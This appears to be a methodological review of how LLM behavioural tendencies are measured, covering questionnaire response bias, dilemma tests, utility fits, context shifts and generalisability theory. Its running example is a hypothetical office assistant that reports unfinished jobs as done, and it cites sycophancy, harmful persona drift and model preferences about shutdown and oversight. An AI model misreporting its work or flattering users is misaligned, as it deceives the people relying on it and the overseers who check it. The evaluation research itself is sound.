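Researchers often measure a scale's reliability with Cronbach's α, which rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them. For k items with an average correlation of r̄, α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄). For example, ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 give an α of 0.94, which most researchers would call excellent. But α can be equally high whether the answers agree because of a trait or because of a bias.

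Meyer and colleagues define response orthogonality as the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. In practice, this depends on how many of the instrument's items are reversed. Among models, the average correlation between items was 0.61 on scales with almost no reversed items and near zero on balanced ones. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reversed items and apparent consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for humans.

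This pattern held in all ten combinations of prompting and scoring that the researchers tried, including ones that showed the model earlier items or flipped the order of the answer options. Trouble with negated sentences did not explain the pattern, since dropping reversed items that contained a negation barely changed the personality results.

Asking models to make choices instead of describing themselves did not remove the problem. In a lottery task, a model that prefers option B whatever it contains will seem to like risk if B is always the risky choice. Reliability on balanced behavioural tasks fell to zero or below, although the main analysis included only three such tasks. Evaluators should therefore vary which position or label goes with which behaviour in any multiple-choice test of propensity.

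More capable models had less bias. Among the 46 open models, none larger than 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had less bias than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. The headline percentages mainly reflect the open models, and ten proprietary models are too few for a reliable separate estimate.

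The finding does not directly contradict Serapio-García and colleagues. Their main inventory was nearly balanced, so uniform agreement could not have produced its high reliability. Their prompts created real differences in how one model answered, whereas models differed mostly in bias by default. A developer can therefore use the inventory to check the effect of a persona prompt, but has much weaker grounds for using it to rank models.

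### Do the scores repeat?

Repeating a questionnaire shows whether a model's score is stable, but a response bias can be as stable as a trait. A model that always answers 5, for example, would get the same score every time. Meyer and colleagues found that models' biases kept their direction and size, especially within the same kind of instrument.

Studies have also produced different results on how consistently models answer when a questionnaire is repeated. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. The answers were similar enough across repeats to identify which model had produced them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, found that models' scores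 varied more than people's from one test to the next, and changed when the researchers reworded the items. The results may differ because Shao and colleagues used standard instructions and a fixed item order for their repeats. They also found that profiles depended on the language and the prompt.

The models also differed in how often they gave no valid answer. Even after retries, 13% of items had no valid answer. The rate was 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a difference that an average over the remaining items would hide. Missing answers were most common on scales that ask for a self-description, such as extraversion.

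### Comparing self-descriptions with actions

Even a stable, unbiased score would describe only how a model answers questions about itself. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether such answers predict anything else. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. They compared the scores with five measures of behaviour adapted from psychology:

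| Behaviour | What the model did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones | Willingness to take risks |
| Social bias | Matched terms for two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | How one-sided the matches were |
| Honesty about its knowledge | Answered factual questions, half of them altered to include invented names, and rated its confidence | The gap between confidence and accuracy |
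| Consistency on reflection | Rated its confidence again after reviewing the answer | The gap between the two ratings |
| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion | Whether it switched to the user's view |

Only about 24% of the associations between self-reports and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The share was higher for some large models, at 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, though only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

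This comparison is demanding because it expects traits to have the same consequences in models as in people. A model could be reliably agreeable in tone without giving up its moral judgements, and the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy depends partly on its ability. The analysis for each model also relied on differences between system prompts, random-sampling settings and repeats, so if a model's self-reports barely changed across these, they had little chance of predicting anything.

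In a second experiment, the researchers avoided that last problem by deliberately changing the self-reports. They used three styles of prompt to give models an agreeable persona, and three to give them a self-regulated one. The agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. The self-regulated persona raised self-reported self-regulation without reliably changing how many risks the models took with the cards.

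Serapio-García and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong effect of personas on social media posts. The two experiments had only GPT-4o in common, but the difference in tasks probably matters more than the difference in models. A model can express a persona through its choice of words in a post or a questionnaire, whereas the card task requires it to make a decision. Persona prompts may change a model's style more easily than its decisions, so a questionnaire can reflect the style without predicting the decisions.

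### Realistic dilemmas instead of self-descriptions

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google (2026) tried to keep the content of psychological questionnaires but have models make choices instead of describing themselves. They used situational judgement tests, which present a realistic dilemma with two possible courses of action. They started with 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and removed those that could not be rephrased as advice, such as "I sweat when anxious", which left 155. A model wrote 16 dilemmas for each remaining statement, and 2,262 dilemmas were left after three people had checked each one.

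In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. All the human participants asked about it preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. For each dilemma, the researchers collected the preferences of ten people, from a pool of 550, and 20 replies from each of 25 models. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each reply by the action it recommended, and its classifications matched the researchers' own in all 100 cases they checked.

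Even the strongest models recommended against the majority's choice in roughly 15–20% of the dilemmas on which 80–90% of people agreed. When people were evenly divided, a model still gave the same recommendation in over 90% of its replies to a dilemma, on average. Repeating a dilemma therefore adds little information, and the test is strong because it includes many different dilemmas.

The researchers also asked the models to rate the statements behind the dilemmas, reworded as general advice ("I recommend that a person should…"). For this comparison they used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, because an obviously sensible answer could hide a model's own leaning. Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

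The contrast between self-reports and advice is weaker than it looks, because the midpoint of a rating scale and a 50% rate of impulsive advice don't necessarily represent the same level of impulsiveness. That rate depends on how tempting the invented dilemmas made each option. Self-reports also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive or more empathetic advice than others. This is stronger evidence of a mismatch, because comparing rankings doesn't require the two scales to share a midpoint.

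The dilemmas are closer to ordinary use than a rating scale, but Taubenfeld and colleagues told models to answer in at most two sentences and recommend exactly one action. Without these instructions, most models often replied that both options were possible. The researchers regard the restricted prompt as a stand-in for a user who insists on a clear recommendation, which is a reasonable use to study. For other users, a profile should describe the hedging. The main results also concern advice in a single reply, though the researchers cite other work suggesting that such tendencies persist in longer conversations. Giving advice also differs from acting, so a model that recommends caution with money might still take risks when it controls the account.

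Situational judgement tests have a mixed record with people too. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that they have often had trouble showing that they measure the intended trait. The tests may measure whether someone knows when a trait is useful instead of how much of it they have. A model that advises waiting might just have learned that financial advice should be cautious. The Google team does not claim to have resolved the wider dispute over whether self-reports are valid. In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, a shorter article with the same title, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) write that settling this is beyond the scope of their work.

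### What a questionnaire score can still support

Models may still have stable tendencies, and Meyer and colleagues themselves warn against concluding otherwise. Items such as "I like to go to parties" assume a body and a social life, so they may reveal little about a model even if it has consistent dispositions of other kinds. Tests designed for models might find tendencies that human inventories miss.

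Questionnaire scores also remain useful when the answers themselves matter. Researchers who use models to stand in for survey participants need to know how the models answer surveys, including any bias towards one end of the scale. A developer can use a questionnaire to check whether a persona prompt has changed how a model presents itself, or repeat the same questionnaire after an update to see whether the answers have shifted. A shift is a reason to check whether the model's behaviour has changed too. In each case, the evaluator should use a balanced set of items, publish the forward and reverse scores separately, and report how many items had no valid answer.

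Claims about how a model behaves need evidence of its behaviour. The office assistant might rate itself 5 on a questionnaire for telling people about unfinished tasks, and then report 6 of 60 unfinished jobs as done. The evaluator can record both results, but she should base her estimate of misreporting on the 60 jobs.

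## How far does behaviour change with the task and setting?

In the office test, each of the 60 impossible jobs came to the assistant as a direct request. In use, the assistant might find the same file missing while writing a cheerful newsletter about the project, or after three hours of conversation. To find out whether the 10% rate would hold in those settings, the evaluator has to choose the right changes to the test. She can change its form by paraphrasing the instructions, reordering the answer options or altering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. She can also change its substance, meaning the task, the audience, the stakes or the earlier turns of the conversation.

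Changing the form of a prompt, for example by paraphrasing it, shows little beyond whether a result depends on the exact wording. If an assistant misreports only when writing for a public audience, forty paraphrases of a request to finish a spreadsheet won't reveal this, because none of them changes the audience. Form and substance can overlap (a message full of typos may suggest a user in a hurry), but many claims that behaviour is stable are based almost entirely on changes of form.

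### One set of values for a whole model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that large language models have coherent value systems, which can be described with a single utility function. This function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and required the answer "A" or "B", usually sampling ten answers per prompt and presenting each pair in both orders.

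They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ_x and a spread σ_x, chosen to fit the choices as well as possible under the formula

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap equal to the square root in the formula gives 84%. If one set of utilities also predicts choices not used to fit them, the model chooses as though it had a single scale of value. The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.

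The researchers checked this result by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, rephrasing the questions, relabelling the options and changing the temperature. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities were highly correlated across these variations. The researchers also placed the questions after long software engineering logs, and the utilities hardly changed as the logs got longer. This is good evidence that length alone doesn't necessarily change a model's choices. But a software log gives a model no reason to choose differently between money and a life, so the test provides little evidence about contexts that do.

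The labelling of the options still affected some answers. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option carried that label. It consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the utilities fit better. It also guards against the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found in lottery tasks, so it is worth doing whether the "A" answers reflect indifference or bias.

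### The same choices inside five writing tasks

Trhlik, O’Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, kept the paired choices but changed the task around them. Their models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task given, which they call the neutral framing. The researchers set the task in one line before the question and, in another after the options, told the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) before answering. Five models made over 1.2 million choices this way. The researchers also repeated both experiments with only one-letter answers and found the same broad patterns.

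In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. Using Llama-3.3-70B, the experiment directly compared changes in substance with changes in form. Changing the writing task produced a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. At the threshold used, about 5% of comparisons would look significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect and paraphrasing had at most a small one. An evaluator who varied only the paraphrasing and temperature would have concluded that the model's choices were stable.

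Relative to its own average, every model ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script, and countries of the Global North higher in the neutral framing. The bare question that most earlier studies used is therefore one more setting that affects the answers. It may even be an unusual one, since few users ask an assistant to choose between countries without saying why, and a model may identify such a question as a test.

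The other experiment used 50 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and fitted utilities separately for each framing. The overall ranking changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between framings. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. The order within narrower groups of outcomes was much less stable. In Qwen3-30B, the correlation for outcomes about human life fell to 0.42 between the two most different framings. Seven outcomes each involved preventing one death in a different world region. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above six of these when writing a school essay, above two in the video script, and above none in the other framings.

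These results are compatible because small changes in rank barely lower the rank correlation over a long and varied list. If every outcome in a list of 50 moves two or three places, the correlation is still about 0.98. The same moves in a list of 14 lower it to about 0.80. The first figure is reassuring to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model values human life above a kayak, but safety questions tend to concern outcomes ranked closer together, whose order can change with small moves.

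Trhlik and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the model most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B the least, but outcomes moved an average of 2.6 places in Claude and 2.7 in Llama. The models differed more in how many of these shifts were statistically significant, with 33% for Claude and 12% for Llama. This is probably because Claude's choices were less noisy, which makes a shift of the same size easier to detect. The appendix to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* supports this explanation for the neutral framing, where Claude picked the same country in both answer orders about 92% of the time and Llama about 79%.

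### What a shifted exchange rate means

An exchange rate is the amount of one outcome that is worth as much as another. In an invented example, a model's choices in a news article give a utility of 3.0 to preventing a death and 1.5 to receiving $1 million, with "no change" set at zero. Trhlik and colleagues would divide the first by the second to get an exchange rate of 2. In a Reddit post, the utility of preventing the death stays at 3.0 but that of the money falls to about 0.61, so the rate rises to 4.94, which is 2.47 times as high.

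The order is the same in both settings, and so are most of the choices. With a spread of 1 for each outcome, the model would prevent the death in 86% of choices in the article and 95% in the post. The ranking alone would show no difference between the settings, but a published claim that "a life is worth twice as much as $1 million to this model" would be wrong by a wide margin in the post.

Trhlik and colleagues found the factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes, averaged over the five models. It ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This factor compares the largest of five rates with the smallest, so it describes the extremes. A typical shift between two framings was a factor of 1.55. Ratios also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains why some pairs in Mistral Small 4 shifted by a factor of more than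 150.

The median factor for money against human life was 1.89, from which the researchers conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. Their calculation does not establish this, because they divided utilities, and the utility of money need not rise in proportion to the dollar amount. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes the general point that a consistent ordering does not by itself determine coherent dollar amounts.

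Mazeika and colleagues calculated their exchange rates differently. They asked about various quantities of each good, fitted a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of N units, and looked for quantities with equal utility. From these, they concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The factor of 2.47 can't simply be applied to that ratio, but it gives good reason to doubt that the ratio would hold in a different task. Anyone who quotes the ratio should add that it came from bare questions.

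### Personality scores after a divorce

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 60-point Big Five inventory to four models and two agent systems before and after telling them that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had gone through one of six life events. The study produced 39,240 trait records.

Repeated personality scores varied very little when the models were given no situation. After a prompt about divorce, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion score fell by 10.3. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism score rose by more than 14 points. AutoGen, an agent system running on GPT-4o-mini, lost nearly 20 points of conscientiousness in several locations where GPT-4o-mini alone typically lost about two. The scaffold therefore seems to matter as well.

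It is less clear what these shifts measure. The prompts told the models to take the situation into account, so a model that gives more anxious answers after being told it is newly divorced may just be following instructions. We wouldn't expect the office assistant to become careless with spreadsheets because a user mentions a divorce, and the inventory can't show whether it would. Yu and colleagues also compare the size of the shifts with human data, but their summary coefficients are hard to reconcile with the point changes. For example, Claude's coefficient is smaller for divorce (0.071) than for marriage (0.114). The direction of the changes is therefore safer to rely on than the claim that models react far more strongly than people.

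### Long conversations

Repeating a test in fresh conversations can't detect behaviour that changes as a conversation goes on, and more repeats can make that behaviour look more stable than it is. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models playing a patient filled in a symptom questionnaire in 50 independent conversations. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, they gave the same score all 50 times. Yet over nine exchanges of neutral dialogue within a single conversation, the scores rose in four of five models.

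Characters and values set by a prompt often fade. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic became less hostile over 100 turns, especially DeepSeek and GPT, while Gemini 2.5 Flash held the style best. Models told to be cold became warmer. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) set a high or low level of benevolence only in the first turn, and the answers moved back towards neutral over 100 turns. But *Drift No More?* (2025) found that departures from a user's original instructions levelled off, and that reminders of the goal reduced them.

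In the two studies of fading prompts, models moved back towards their default behaviour, which suggests that they have a default to return to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied movement away from it. They had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it produces text. The activations differed mainly according to how closely the role resembled the ordinary helpful assistant, and the researchers used this axis to track the models during conversations. Coding and other bounded tasks kept the models near the assistant end. They moved away from it when a vulnerable user made emotional disclosures or when they were pressed to reflect on their own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

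Together with the software logs, this suggests that the topic of a long conversation matters more than its length. An evaluator who tests a coding assistant over 100 turns of coding might correctly report no drift without learning how the same model would behave in a companionship app.

Some studies find little drift even in social settings. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated personas value profiles drawn from survey data and let them talk to each other. On the stricter of two measures, values changed in 1.9% of the personas run on GPT-4o and 6.4% of those run on Gemma-4-E4B. This measure compares a persona's first two conversations with its complete history, so a persona that abandoned its assigned values in the first conversation and never returned to them would count as stable.

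Evidence on the effect of language is also mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found much the same utilities in all seven languages they tried, whereas Shao and colleagues found that questionnaire profiles differed between Chinese and English. The two studies used different models and instruments, so neither result establishes whether a new model's profile would change with language.

### Does a context-dependent model have a profile?

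One possible conclusion is that a model has no behavioural profile independent of the setting. If the neutral framing has no special authority, no single setting shows what the model is really like. An average over settings depends on which ones the evaluator happened to include. She could report each setting separately, but those results would not predict behaviour in the new settings that users will always bring. Wang and colleagues partly support this conclusion, arguing that a model's personality traits are not fixed and that its scores form a shifting distribution that depends on the input.

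The other reading follows from the dispositional account of Voudouris and colleagues, which ties every propensity to conditions. If the office assistant misreports mostly when nobody will review its work, that dependence is probably the most useful information in its profile.

I think the second reading is right in principle, but it needs evidence for each model, because "it depends on the context" describes an orderly model and an erratic one equally well. The test is whether a pattern found in some settings predicts behaviour in others. Trhlik and colleagues provide only some of this evidence. All five models shifted in the same direction, which random variation would rarely produce. But a video script differs from a news article in audience, formality and use of the first person all at once, so the result does not show which of these would matter in, say, a legal letter. The study also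 leaves open whether the framing changed the model's preferences or its guess about what the user wanted. Both explanations fit the same finished article, but they could lead to different predictions for a new task.

### Telling order from noise

Suppose the office evaluator tests two assistants with four wordings of each situation, using enough runs that chance plays little part. These are invented false-report rates:

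| Assistant | Reviewer mentioned, wordings 1 to 4 | No reviewer mentioned, wordings 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Orderly | 2%, 3%, 1%, 2% | 18%, 20%, 16%, 18% |
| Erratic | 2%, 15%, 9%, 14% | 18%, 4%, 11%, 7% |

With wording 1 alone, both assistants appear to misreport far more when nobody will check. Averaged over all four wordings, the first assistant still does, but the second misreports 10% of the time in both situations. The second assistant's rates still vary more than chance would explain, so a significance test between any two prompts would not have distinguished the two assistants. The evaluator needs repeats of the same prompt to measure chance variation, paraphrases to measure the effect of wording, and then new scenarios to see whether the pattern recurs.

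Real tests can look more like the second row. In a five-day training project, participants rewrote seven prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy in 26 ways and ran them on 14 models. On sycophancy, nearly all the models' scores changed more between wordings than between repeats of the original, so wording had some effect. But the effects on a given model did not carry over to the other tests or to other models. The main exception was presenting a question as hypothetical, which increased sycophancy, mostly in the less capable models. With so few prompts and only four repeats of each variant, we can't tell whether the other effects were real quirks of particular models or largely noise.

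Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for order in seemingly inconsistent choices. They had seven open models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one ordering plus equal random noise on every option, its choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and the order of options stayed the same.

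That result alone does not refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula gives each outcome its own spread, and unequal spreads can also break the rule. Persistent cycles are harder to reconcile with the formula. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete, and no single ordering is consistent with all three majority choices.

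Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a model with up to five orderings, in which each choice draws on one of them at random. To guard against overfitting, they hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices in those pairs from the rest. In most cases, several orderings predicted the hidden choices at least as well as one did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. Noise would not produce these gains, because a chance pattern in one set of pairs does not help predict choices in another.

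Some orderings may reflect mistakes rather than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the dominant one, which looks like a consistent confusion about Denver. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering for the moral dilemmas, although it needed about three for the jokes. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between comparisons could look like multiple orderings, and that nobody has yet independently confirmed the orderings. Their method also treats the choice of ordering as random, so it can show that a model has two ways of answering but not which situations bring out each one.

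## How much of a measured tendency belongs to the model rather than the test?

The office evaluator has measured misreporting only by running simulated jobs in one scaffold and having one judge score them. A colleague might use a forced choice instead, describing an impossible job and asking whether the assistant would (A) tell the user about the missing file or (B) send a summary that looks finished. If the two methods give different rates, part of each result comes from the method. The evaluator can estimate how large that part is with generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published in 1972 for psychological and educational tests. A student's mark on such a test can depend on the examiner and the choice of questions as well as on the student.

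### Splitting a score into parts

The theory separates the object of measurement, which is what the evaluator wants to learn about, from the conditions of measurement. Here the objects are models, and the conditions are the scenarios, instruments, judges and scaffolds the evaluator used. She treats these conditions as samples from a wider set that would have served equally well.

Suppose she tests three assistants with two instruments, the simulated task and the forced choice, using so many runs that chance plays almost no part. These are invented rates of misreporting:

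| Assistant | Simulated task | Forced choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| B | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| C | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Average | 15% | 25% | 20% |

Model A misreports less than model B on the simulated task but more on the forced choice, so which of the two is better depends on the test. Model C misreports the most on both.

Each rate is the sum of the overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the instrument, and an interaction, which is whatever remains. A's rate on the forced choice is 20 − 5 + 5 + 5 = 25. A's interactions are −5 on the simulated task and +5 on the forced choice, B's are the reverse, and C's are zero.

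The evaluator can now estimate how much of the difference between the assistants would remain if the instruments changed. The assistants' averages of 15, 15 and 30 have a variance of 75, but interactions produce some of that spread. The squared interactions add up to 100, and dividing by 2, the number of interactions that can vary freely once the row and column averages are known, gives an interaction variance of 50. Averaging over two instruments halves it to 25. Subtracting 25 from 75 leaves 50 as the estimated variance of the stable differences between assistants. Three assistants and two instruments are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, but a larger study follows the same steps.

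The generalisability coefficient is the stable share of the variance in the averaged scores:

G = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mi² / n_i)

Here σ_m² is the variance of the stable differences between models, σ_mi² is the variance of the interaction between model and instrument, and n_i is the number of instruments. The ratio is 50/75, or 0.67, with two instruments and 50/100, or 0.50, with one. In practice the denominator also has a term for chance variation between runs.

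Rearranging the formula gives the odds of G, G/(1 − G), as n_i × σ_m²/σ_mi². The odds therefore grow in proportion to the number of instruments. In the example, they are 1 with one instrument, 2 with two and 4 with four, and odds of 4 correspond to a coefficient of 0.80. A decision study uses the variances from one study in this way to predict the coefficient of another design. By convention, researchers ask for a coefficient of about 0.70 in research and 0.80 for decisions about an individual case.

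### Deciding what counts as error

The forced choice raised the average rate by 10 points. This doesn't affect the ranking of the assistants, so the coefficient above doesn't include it. But it does affect a claim such as "A misreports 15% of the time". With a single instrument, that figure would have been 5% or 25%. An evaluator who wants to state a rate, or compare it with a fixed limit, has to count the effects of the conditions themselves as error, along with the interactions.

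The evaluator also has to decide which conditions she wants to generalise over. If a company will only ever run its assistant in one scaffold, she can test that scaffold and make no claim about others. Variation across scenarios needs particular care because a change in behaviour when nobody will review the work is part of the model's profile. If scores change only because a different judge reads the same transcripts, the difference is measurement error.

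Instruments are harder to classify. A forced choice and a simulated task may disagree because one of them measures misreporting poorly, or because an assistant's choices between stated options and its behaviour during a task reflect separate tendencies. The coefficient measures how much the two instruments disagree but can't distinguish between these causes. It also can't distinguish a bias shared by every sampled condition from a stable property of the model, a limitation Meyer and colleagues found in α.

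### Five instruments, the same outcomes

Comparing published studies of model preferences cannot show how much the instrument matters, because the studies differ in several respects at once. Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences, while *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) found them in only 10.4% of the model-category combinations it tested. The two studies used different models, outcomes and prompts. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) kept the models and outcomes fixed and varied the instrument.

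The study covered eight models and 15 outcomes that might matter to a model's welfare, such as shutdown, the loss of memory between conversations, and human oversight. Each model faced every outcome through five instruments, five times each, for a total of 11,400 scored prompts:

- a forced choice between two described outcomes
- a prediction by the model of its own forthcoming choice
- a game in which the model collects points until a stated cost becomes too high, with the cost described in numbers
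- the same kind of game, with the cost described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth as much as another.

Because the five instruments produce scores in different units, Hung rescaled the scores of each model on each instrument to a common mean and spread. This removes any overall difference between models, so the object of measurement is a model's profile, meaning how it orders the 15 outcomes. These are the variances that remained:

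| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome (an ordering common to all models and instruments) | 0.1883 |
| Instrument × outcome (changes of order that all models share) | 0.3124 |
| Model × outcome (a model's own departures from the common order, stable across instruments) | 0.0279 |
| Model × instrument × outcome (departures that change with the instrument) | 0.1963 |
| Variation between repeats | 0.3279 |

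Apart from chance, only the third and fourth rows show differences between models. The fourth accounts for 87.6% of their total (0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279)). So when a model ordered the outcomes differently from other models, most of that difference disappeared or changed when Hung used another instrument.

With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

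A coefficient of 0.348 corresponds to odds of 0.348/0.652, or about 0.533, which is 0.1065 per instrument. One instrument therefore gives a coefficient of 0.1065/1.1065, or about 0.10, which falls to 0.05 with a single repeat. Reaching 0.80 requires odds of 4, and 4/0.1065 is 37.5, so an evaluator would need about 38 instruments. Adding repeats helps much less, since ten instead of five would raise the coefficient only to 0.378, and the formula gives 0.42 for an unlimited number.

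### How far to trust the result

Hung checked whether the method would find an instrument effect where none existed, by simulating 200 studies in which each model had a single profile that determined its answers on all five instruments. The instrument-dependent share averaged 27.8% in these simulations and never exceeded 44.2%. In the real data, the share stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% after Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that fit the verbal scale poorly. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that the measured differences between models depend mostly on which of these instruments is used.

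The figure of 38 instruments is much less certain. Even with unlimited repeats, a share of 77.7% would imply about 14 instruments and a share of 93.4% about 57. The projection also assumes that new instruments would differ from one another about as much as these five do, and some of the five were near-duplicates. Averaged over models, the forced choice and the self-prediction produced almost identical orderings of the outcomes (a correlation of 0.99), and the two point-collecting games agreed closely (0.86). The forced choice was almost uncorrelated with the numerical game (0.01) and weakly negatively correlated with the verbal game (−0.29). Hung wrote part of the verbal game's wording for this study and acknowledges that an error in the direction of its scoring could have produced the negative value.

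The coefficient of 0.348 also describes how well the instruments tell models apart, not how well they measure one model. A measure of how a single model orders the outcomes can also count as signal the ordering it shares with other models. Hung's variances then give a coefficient of about 0.65 with five instruments and 0.27 with one, and about 11 instruments would reach 0.80. A single instrument is still a weak basis for a claim, but five instruments measure one model more reliably than the 0.348 figure suggests.

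The study has other weaknesses. Hung, an independent author, ran it during a short research sprint, on one date and through one service for accessing the models. The statistical method required a score in every cell, so Hung excluded three models with too many unusable answers from the main analysis: Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes, a model built on the same Llama weights. Hermes often ran past the length limit, while Claude refused 18.4% of prompts and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. The result therefore describes five models that answer almost anything, and may not hold for models that decline.

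Rescaling can also exaggerate disagreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the analysis although 96% of its exchange-rate answers were zero. Giving such uniform scores the same spread as the others magnifies the few answers that differ. This can't explain the main result, which held when the exchange-rate instrument was removed.

Reliability varied widely between outcomes. The reliability coefficient was 0.894 for attitudes to human oversight and 0.769 for attitudes to criticism. It was estimated at zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation, so these instruments could not separate the five models on those outcomes, though this does not mean that the models were indifferent to them. With only five models, the coefficient for any outcome could change considerably if different models were selected.

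Hung planned a behavioural task but did not build it, so the study compares only five ways of asking. Results from the office evaluator's simulated jobs might agree with each other better than results from these five instruments do, or they might not agree with any of the instruments.

### Scaffolds, benchmarks and a very wide interval

Evaluators also often test a model in only one scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the handling of safe and unsafe requests. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. One let the model use simple tools, another added a second copy of the model as a critic, and the third, called map-reduce, had the model split the question into parts, answer them separately and combine the answers.

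Among the 60,112 scored answers, those on sycophancy show most clearly how an average can hide differences between models. Map-reduce changed the average rate of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 percentage points, but on the same items the rate fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4. The test format may be part of the reason, because the questions were multiple-choice and map-reduce usually gave the model the separate parts without the answer options.

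In a smaller experiment with matched questions, GPT-5.2 scored highest for resisting sycophancy in multiple choice, while Opus 4.6 scored highest in open-ended answers. This difference may not be due to format alone, because a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones.

Gringras then asked whether a model's average over all the benchmarks and scaffolds would place it reliably among other models. The analysis covered the five models with complete data, leaving out Gemini 3 Pro, which had no usable sycophancy data. The reliability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance, so a model that did well on one benchmark often did less well on another. In a decision study, Gringras projected a coefficient of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks.

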